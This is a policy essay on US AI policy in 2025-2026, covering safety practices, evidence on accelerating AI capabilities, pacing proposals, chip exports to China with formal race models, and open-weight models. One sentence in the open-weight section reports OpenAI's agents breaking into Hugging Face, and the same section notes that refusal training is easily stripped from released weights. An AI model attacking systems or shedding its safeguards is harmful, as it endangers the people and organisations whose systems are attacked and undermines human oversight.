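All the large American developers faced the same federal policy in 2025. Yet between May and August, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced biological safeguards while xAI released Grok 4 without a report and deleted its thresholds. Policy alone cannot explain this difference, so management, commercial position and the views of staff must account for much of it.

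However, the comparison cannot show whether every company would have been slightly more careful under Biden's order, because the gaps between them would look the same either way. The effect may also have varied by company. When officials stop asking about safety testing, little changes at a company that already tests its models and publishes the results, but those questions might have made a real difference at xAI.

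Other factors were already affecting developers' safety practices before the revocation in January 2025. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The White House was still urging caution at the time.

Testing also became harder as models improved. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because developers release stronger models before such a study is finished. It is hard to apply a rule that requires a company to stop at a threshold when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed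 it.

The companies stress competition more than any other cause. It explains OpenAI's clause about rivals and much of Anthropic's retreat, and both companies were already worried about less careful competitors while Biden was in office. But to the extent that federal policy intensified competition, the two are not separate explanations.

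## Whether government policy sped up frontier development

Frontier development got faster in 2025 and 2026, as critics of the turn had feared. To blame policy, they would also have to show that the speed-up began after January 2025 and that the government's measures were large enough to cause it.

### How fast development moved

The best-known measure of pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the tasks to a model, fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human times, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon usually works much faster than a person, and it cannot do every job that takes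 a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the tasks are tidier than real work and need less background knowledge.

In March 2025 METR reported that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than threefold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

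The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the human times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, recalculated the trend to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons.

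*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the training that turns it into an assistant. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. But two broader indices of capability show no such acceleration. METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without its capabilities improving as much.

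### When the acceleration began

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace by fitting eight curves to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted the results of later models. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures: Epoch AI's own general index, METR's time horizons, and a set of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast.

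OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, in September 2024, two months before Trump won the election, so policy in 2025 cannot have caused the break in the trend. It could have helped to keep the faster trend going, for instance by supplying more computing power for the new kind of training, but critics of the turn usually make a much larger claim.

Epoch's dating is approximate. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, and the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed this easier range mostly in 2023 and 2024, so METR's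 plot probably overstates progress in those years and understates the speed-up since. This weakens the time-horizon evidence for a break in 2024, though Epoch found the same break in its index and in mathematics.

There is also direct evidence that progress was faster after the turn began. Ryan Greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the horizon doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, up to August. Larger changes followed at individual companies.

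| Start of break | What sped up | Size | Explanations other than policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Three of Epoch's four measures | Two to three times | Reasoning models |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic's models | About twice | AI-assisted research, or reasoning training that arrived late |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI's pretraining loss | About seven times | Delayed gains from earlier research, or AI assistance |

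The late-2025 break has been investigated most thoroughly. Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range: 1.3 to three times), and that AI doing AI research probably explained most of the difference. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

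If METR is right, AI assistance must be very strong, with a much larger effect than any permit or tax break. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress depends on chips for experiments and training as well as on researchers' labour. On that reasoning, AI would have had to multiply labour by four to nine to double the overall pace, and by perhaps ten to sustain it as the easier discoveries ran out. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

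In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong doubts that AI assistance explains the faster progress. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each had one speed-up, in which the pace of progress roughly doubled, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later. Either way, a federal policy that applied equally to both companies doesn't explain well why they sped up more than a year apart.

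The break in OpenAI's loss also has a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI failed for about two years to scale up pretraining. Its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Such a break would occur if a company fixed an old problem and then applied a backlog of improvements on hardware it had accumulated in the meantime. Policy might have helped with the hardware.

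### What the government could speed up

Policy could affect frontier developers mainly through the supply of data centres, which companies were already building quickly. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $230 billion on capital projects in 2024. On January 3, 2025, seventeen days before the inauguration, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that fiscal year. By early February, the four companies planned to spend about $320 billion in 2025, and the administration had hardly had time to influence those plans.

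The largest project to receive Trump's public endorsement was Stargate, which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle presented at the White House on January 21, 2025. They intended to invest $500 billion of private money over four years. Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024. Presidential support may have reassured lenders and local officials, but its effect on construction is unknown, and the first buildings would have gone up without it.

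Faster federal permits arrived too late to matter much by December 2026. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up their reviews of large data centres. Most data centres stand on private land, where local governments, state regulators and utilities control the slowest steps. Developers could also build quickly under the old rules, as xAI did in 2024 when it finished the first phase of its Memphis data centre in about four months.

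Building on federal land was slower still. In July 2025 the Department of Energy picked four of its sites for AI data centres, which it aimed to have running by the end of 2027. Biden's data-centre order of January 14, 2025 had set the same target for federal sites. The main difference was that Biden expected developers to bring enough clean power for their data centres, which might have delayed some of them. Trump's broader electricity policies had mixed effects on supply. His officials kept old coal plants open but obstructed wind and solar projects.

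The tax law of July 2025 did more, and its effect is easier to estimate. Congress let companies deduct the full cost of servers in the year they start using them. Under the old law, they could deduct 40% immediately in 2025 and 20% in 2026, and had to spread the rest over several years. The total deduction is the same, so the benefit is the value of paying tax later. At the 21% corporate rate, and if a company values money a year from now at 7% less than money today, the change is worth about 1.4% of a server's price in 2025 and 1.9% in 2026. If companies buy 2% more when the price falls by 2%, the law raised purchases by about 2%. Economists have found larger responses to earlier tax breaks of this kind, especially at small firms. But advanced chips were scarce, so some of the extra demand would have raised prices instead of adding computing power.

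Tariffs offset some of this. Trump exempted chips and most servers from his broadest tariffs in April 2025, but that summer he raised tariffs on steel, aluminium and many copper products to 50%. If such materials make up 4% of a project's cost, a 50% tariff raises the total by as much as 2%, which cancels the tax benefit. Immigration policy also worked against faster development. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A frontier developer can easily pay that for a star researcher, but a university or a new company may not be able to.

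The absence of the regulation developers had expected freed very little time, because the Commerce Department's reporting rule would have been cheap to follow and had no waiting period. (Looser chip sales to China could have sped up Chinese developers, which is a separate matter from the pace of American ones.)

### How many weeks policy could have added

Suppose that policy raised the computing power available to developers by a fraction p, and that this power would otherwise have multiplied by g each year. Developers then reach any given amount of it earlier by

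Δt = ln(1 + p) / ln(g) years.

Epoch estimates g = 5 for training computation. The table also includes a cautious case with g = 2, because a developer's total stock of chips may grow more slowly than its largest training runs, and the same boost saves more time when growth is slower.

| Increase in computing power due to policy | Time gained at fivefold annual growth | Time gained at twofold annual growth |
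|---|---|---|
| 2% | Less than a week | 1.5 weeks |
| 10% | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 25% | 7 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 50% | 13 weeks | 31 weeks |

The tax change alone would justify the first row. The second row is already generous, because the other measures came late and some of them slowed construction. The third row would be right only if policy caused nearly all the spending that companies had not planned by early February 2025. The four large companies spent around $400 billion that year, a quarter more than they had planned at that point. Demand for AI is a much more likely reason for most of the increase.

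Spending in 2026 is harder to bound this way because there is no plan from before the turn to compare it with. By early that year, the same companies were planning to spend about $650 billion. Investors may have been bolder because they expected the government to leave AI alone, but they had also watched revenue and capabilities grow faster than almost anyone predicted.

The formula leaves out the use of chips for research. In Cotra's simple model, where experiments and labour matter about equally, 10% more computing power makes research about 5% faster. If better methods account for half of all progress and the boost lasted from January 2025 to December 2026, the time gained rises from three weeks to about four. If AI does most of the research, more chips also supply more labour, and the time gained is about six weeks. Even the six-week estimate assumes that AI had been doing most of the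 research since the beginning of 2025, which it had not.

The supply of chips may matter more later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that a shortage of computing power for experiments did not hold back Anthropic's speed-up, but thinks one could still appear. If it does, data centres that policy helped to start in 2025 would become more valuable around 2027 and 2028, when most of the federal sites are also due.

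In the earlier illustration, where the hazard rises steadily over ten years, bringing frontier development forward by three to six weeks raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, assuming defences do not speed up too.

### The chance to slow down

A government can also affect the pace of development by declining to slow it. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies published an open letter to the US government (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories, who later numbered 1,171, included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

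*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing AI development deliberately. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. It said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing the tools even before the government got involved.

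Amodei called for slower development in September. David Sacks, who had shaped the administration's hands-off policy, replied that the leading companies were the frontier and could go ahead without anyone's permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium, warned about China and called safety the companies' responsibility. Sacks wanted product liability lawsuits over harm, rather than an approval regime, to discipline developers (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He said of the public's fears, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

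Sacks was right that a company can slow down without permission, and OpenAI did pause some training in August and September. But his answer does not address the problem raised in the letter, that a company slowing down alone loses ground to its rivals. Liability is also a weak safeguard against catastrophes, because a court can award damages only afterwards and no company could pay for millions of deaths.

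On November 30 Amodei outlined a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements:

- compulsory risk assessments;
- testing and audits;
- outside evaluators working inside the companies;
- speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight;
- a way of pacing the frontier as a whole.

The speed limits might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Amodei still called a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

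Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He had already attacked a draft bill from Anthropic in October because it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of its ideas "could be reasonable" for true frontier companies. His objection to the threshold is fair, since models well behind the frontier exceeded it by 2026, but raising the threshold would address it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that reactions outside Anthropic were generally chilly.

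Whether these refusals count as effects of the turn depends on what a government still committed to the 2023 approach would have done. In 2025 it would probably have done nothing to slow development. EO 14110 gave nobody the power to delay a model, Biden was promoting data centres himself, and the leading companies were not asking for a slowdown. Such a government would also have had no agreed way to measure progress. Researchers were still debating how to do so in December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was willing to work on shared measures but saw several drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

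There is a better case for counting the refusals from July 2026 on, because by then the companies were asking for help and a government more worried about catastrophe might well have agreed. Such a government would still have needed Congress to make a waiting period binding. If it had a one-in-four chance of imposing a single wait of 60 to 90 days by the end of 2026, the turn removed about 15 to 22 days of expected delay. That is close to the three weeks by which a 10% increase in computing power would have sped up development.

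A delay lowers risk only if companies use the time to make their models safer and foreign developers do not take the lead. A pacing law is still possible. Amodei credits the White House with an accord that recommended steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. Democratic leaders, who will soon control Congress, have joined the calls for legislation, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that they may face resistance from the White House. If they pass a pacing law in 2027, the 2025 turn to AI opportunity will have postponed it by some months, at a time when AI capabilities are advancing much faster than in 2025.

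## Looser chip exports and competition with China

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. The US government can therefore influence how many developers get near the frontier and how far ahead the leader is. A company short of chips can still learn the leader's methods, but it does so later and runs fewer experiments.

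Chip policy could change catastrophic risk even if oversight of American companies stayed the same. Biden barred sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. Trump loosened that ban in 2025 and early 2026, then tightened other controls in November 2026. Critics fear the sales will erode the lead that lets American developers be careful. Defenders hope the sales will keep China dependent on American technology and perhaps make it less hostile.

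### Models of racing

Researchers have built several formal models of such a race. The best known comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first.
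- That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 2, the widest possible difference in skill is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

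Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. The answer depends on what the teams know. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, they all choose

s = μ / (en)

A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, because the team gets s instead of s(1 − e). But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives the formula.

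If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), so stronger teams are more careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety is

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead in capability over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level of s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it, which is at least as good as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. (Where any of these formulas gives more than 1, safety is total.)

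With μ = 2, the chances of disaster work out as follows:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. So does knowing more about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Extra teams reduce the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a larger field is then more likely to be strong, and so careful.

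Developers today can judge one another's models from public tests, so the last column is the closest to reality. Its formula, Δ/e, can represent both sides of the export dispute. Selling chips to China may shrink the lead, Δ, and make the leader less careful, but it may also reduce the enmity, e, which has the opposite effect. If both fall by a tenth, the leader is as careful as before.

In this formula only the nearest rival counts, and the leading American company's nearest rival is usually another American company. Its lead over the best Chinese developer still matters because Congress can make all American developers slow down together, but not Chinese ones. That lead is therefore roughly the time the United States could spend on caution without falling behind.

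Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached different conclusions about resources in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety, whereas the teams in the 2013 model have no budgets and trade one for the other. Extra resources always bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of work) sooner, but they can also pay for safety. When there are few firms, more resources for each can lower the chance that AGI ends in disaster. Beyond a critical number of firms, more resources raise that chance.

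Above that number, the firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Similarly, in the 2013 model, every team drops all its precautions when skill hardly matters, even though disaster is then almost certain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that spreading the same resources over more firms increases the risk, without the exception for strong fields. On their account, chips are dangerous if they bring a new competitor into the race, but not necessarily if they help an existing Chinese developer. The parallel is loose, since export policy gives resources only to firms that are behind.

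Theorists also disagree about what happens when two rivals are level. Under Δ/e, a tie means no safety at all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players race however large the catastrophe would be, because both would suffer it equally and so it doesn't affect their decisions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. When the firms are level, both pause if they are only a little beyond what safety research can handle, but both race if they are far beyond it. In that model, a smaller American lead could make mutual restraint easier. It is unclear which of these models resembles the real race, so theory cannot settle whether selling chips is dangerous.

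### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department announces it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
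| November 2025 | Companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia may buy up to 35,000 top chips each | Looser, though not for China |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200 to China for a 25% share | Looser |
| January 2026 | Commerce Department starts to review H200 licences case by case | Looser, with conditions |
| November 2026 | New limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

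The AI Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system that let close allies buy chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept China shut out. Direct sales to China would hardly have changed. The rule would have mattered more in places such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent chips in data centres and smugglers buy them. According to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the rule also added a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models, which might have made them harder to steal.

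Exporters were due to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. BIS did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, so for eighteen months exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

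Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with Biden's limits. It has about 15% of the H200's raw computing power but fast memory, which makes it useful for running existing models. The licence requirement of April 2025 stopped sales at once, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The US government reversed this in July, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from such sales. Then Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip and summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws. The reversal therefore had almost no effect on sales. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, down from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April.

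Trump's decision on December 8, 2025 to allow H200 exports to China was potentially much bigger than allowing H20 exports. The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 on paper, and companies can train large models on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15. Until then, its default had been to refuse licences for these exports.

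The conditions, in the text on the Federal Register's site, included:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received.
- Production for China could not take factory capacity from chips of the same or a better grade for American customers.
- Chinese buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users.

The government collected its 25% as a tariff by routing the chips to China through the United States (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the most advanced chipmaking machines remained off limits.

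### Licences and deliveries

From December 2025 to May 2026, BIS approved the shipment of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had applied for. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). At least 272,000 of the chips, or 31%, were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

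Very few of the H200 chips reached China, and none had arrived by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

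The main obstacle to chip exports to China was the Chinese government. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) describes how China approved chip imports case by case and made companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out.

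Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter to October 25, 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold, but at $25,000 to $35,000 each, the total would be roughly 70,000 to 95,000, or about a tenth of what BIS had approved. On November 17 Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive a few days earlier, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them.

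The importance of 95,000 chips depends on how many China already had. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each has about three quarters of an H200's computing power on paper, so the American deliveries equal at most a fifth of Huawei's planned production for the year. Estimates of China's total stock vary widely. If it was equivalent to one to two million H200s in the autumn of 2026, the deliveries added 4% to 10%, and the full 879,000 would have added 44% to 88%.

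The formula that converted American computing power into time also applies to China. If Chinese developers' computing power otherwise grows between twofold and fivefold a year, the delivered chips let them reach a given level of computing power one to seven weeks sooner. All the approved chips would have let them reach it three to eleven months sooner.

Smuggling may have supplied more chips than the licences did. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, told senators in early December that he believed smuggling was going on (Faisal, 2026, *Beijing Warns US Chip Curbs Are Building a 'Technological Iron Curtain'*).

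### The new rule on rented chips

Under the controls that Biden enforced, a Chinese company could legally train on American chips by renting them in a foreign data centre. On November 19, 2026, BIS closed much of this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, far below what a frontier training run needs. BIS also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempted American companies operating there.

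In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Congress had been pressing for tougher controls for months, and in July lawmakers moved to put three export-control bills aimed at China into the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

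In December 2026, US policy was looser than Biden's on selling the H200 and stricter on renting chips abroad. Nvidia was not using its licences. Data centres that already served Chinese companies had until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the new rule had not yet had much effect.

Chinese developers may have gained more from the eighteen months without a working limit on data centres in third countries than from the H200 licences. If the Diffusion Rule had applied from May 2025, it would have reduced the number of chips companies could put in the countries where Chinese customers rent them. Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips those customers used.

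### Whether the American lead shrank

Neither of two estimates suggests that Chinese models were catching up with American ones during the turn's first year, as they should have after the chips arrived if chip sales were eroding the American lead. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of four to fourteen months. Stanford's AI Index reported that the American advantage in users' votes had grown from 1.7% in February 2025 to 2.7% by March 2026.

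But both figures predate the first H200 deliveries. A company needs months to install chips and train a model on them, so any effect of the licensed sales would appear in 2027. The figures do show that Chinese developers could stay within a year of the frontier without licensed H200s, by using domestic, older, rented and smuggled chips, training more efficiently and learning from American models.

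Seven weeks, the top of the range for the delivered chips, would be nearly a quarter of a seven-month lead, while one week would be negligible. Either would raise the risk only if American developers or officials responded by taking less care. Anthropic blamed competitors when it dropped its promise to pause, but it did not single out Chinese ones. OpenAI paused training twice in August and September 2026, while H200s were arriving in China. The perceived threat probably affects politicians more than developers, since opponents of a slowdown regularly cite China and did so before any H200s were delivered.

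The sales also weaken the case that the turn lowered risk. That case depends on a secure American lead, and selling American chips to China, the main competitor, does not make the lead more secure. In January 2026 Amodei, who wants the United States to stay ahead, compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Full delivery of the approved chips could have closed much of a seven-month gap. The Chinese government was mostly responsible for preventing this, so the US government deserves little credit for the sales' small effect.

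### Dependence and the sense of blockade

Huang argued for selling to China on commercial and strategic grounds. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The argument is that if Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they will keep writing software for them, and Huawei will have fewer customers and less money to improve its own chips.

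This implies that Chinese orders would move from Huawei to Nvidia once sales were legal. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that many Chinese companies wanted to buy American chips. But their government would not let them, and James reports that domestic chips have taken over the market. Beijing was evidently willing to accept a shortage of computing power to build its own industry.

The argument is also weak if Huawei can sell every chip it makes, because an imported H200 then adds to China's supply instead of replacing a Huawei chip. In that case, access to advanced chipmaking machines and memory limits Huawei's output, and the controls on the machines stayed in place. Large imports over many years might still have discouraged investment in Chinese chips, but a few months of small deliveries could not test that.

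The other possible benefit is a calmer rivalry. A government that feels threatened may race harder, or trust its opponent less in talks on limits. If chip sales reduce that feeling, Chinese officials should have been more relaxed in the first half of 2026 and angrier after November. The anger after November is clear. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within a day of the new rule and complained that the rule departed from an "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In December a foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of creating a "technological iron curtain".

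Such statements are weak evidence, because a government objects to sanctions whether or not they change its plans. This one also came days before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping (Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*), when both sides had reason to bargain in public. China's purchases are better evidence. When American export policy was loosest, Beijing rationed the chips on offer and pushed its companies towards domestic ones. It seems to have expected the supply to be cut off again, and Nvidia had stopped shipping within a year of Trump's decision.

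## Government support for open-weight models

Chip controls slow Chinese developers, but they do not restrict access to models whose weights are already public. In July 2025, the Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish weights too. Of all the actions in the opportunity turn, this one could in principle do the most lasting damage, because no later government can reverse a release.

### Why published weights matter for catastrophic risk

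*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor the model's users or withdraw the model. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which is often easy to undo.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single skilled team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and republish it for people who could not have done the work themselves. A company can also weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

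All of this mainly concerns misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be right so far, but nobody could switch off every copy of an open model that turned out to pursue its own aims.

Openness also helps with safety. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, study the model's internals and repeat one another's experiments. Defenders can run the model on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos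 of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

### What the Action Plan changed

The White House gave several reasons for supporting open models. Start-ups can use them without depending on a supplier, businesses can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. It also saw "geostrategic value" in American models becoming the world's standard. AGORA's text of the plan lists five actions:

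- develop a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics need not sign long contracts;
- give researchers more access to companies' computing, models and data through a national pilot programme;
- build a permanent organisation to run that programme;
- publish a new national plan for AI research;
- bring companies together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

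None of these measures paid a frontier developer to publish weights or called for testing before release. The plan left the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer".

Under Biden, too, developers had been free to decide whether to release their models' weights. EO 14110 had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, what to do about open weights. In its July 2024 report, NTIA considered restricting them, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring and preparing to respond, and advised against restrictions "at this time".

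NTIA based this on *marginal risk*, the danger that open weights add to what closed models and other tools already make possible. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as saying that even with perfect forecasts of performance, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". NTIA therefore wanted the government to collect evidence, if appropriate by compelling developers to undergo audits and disclose information, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

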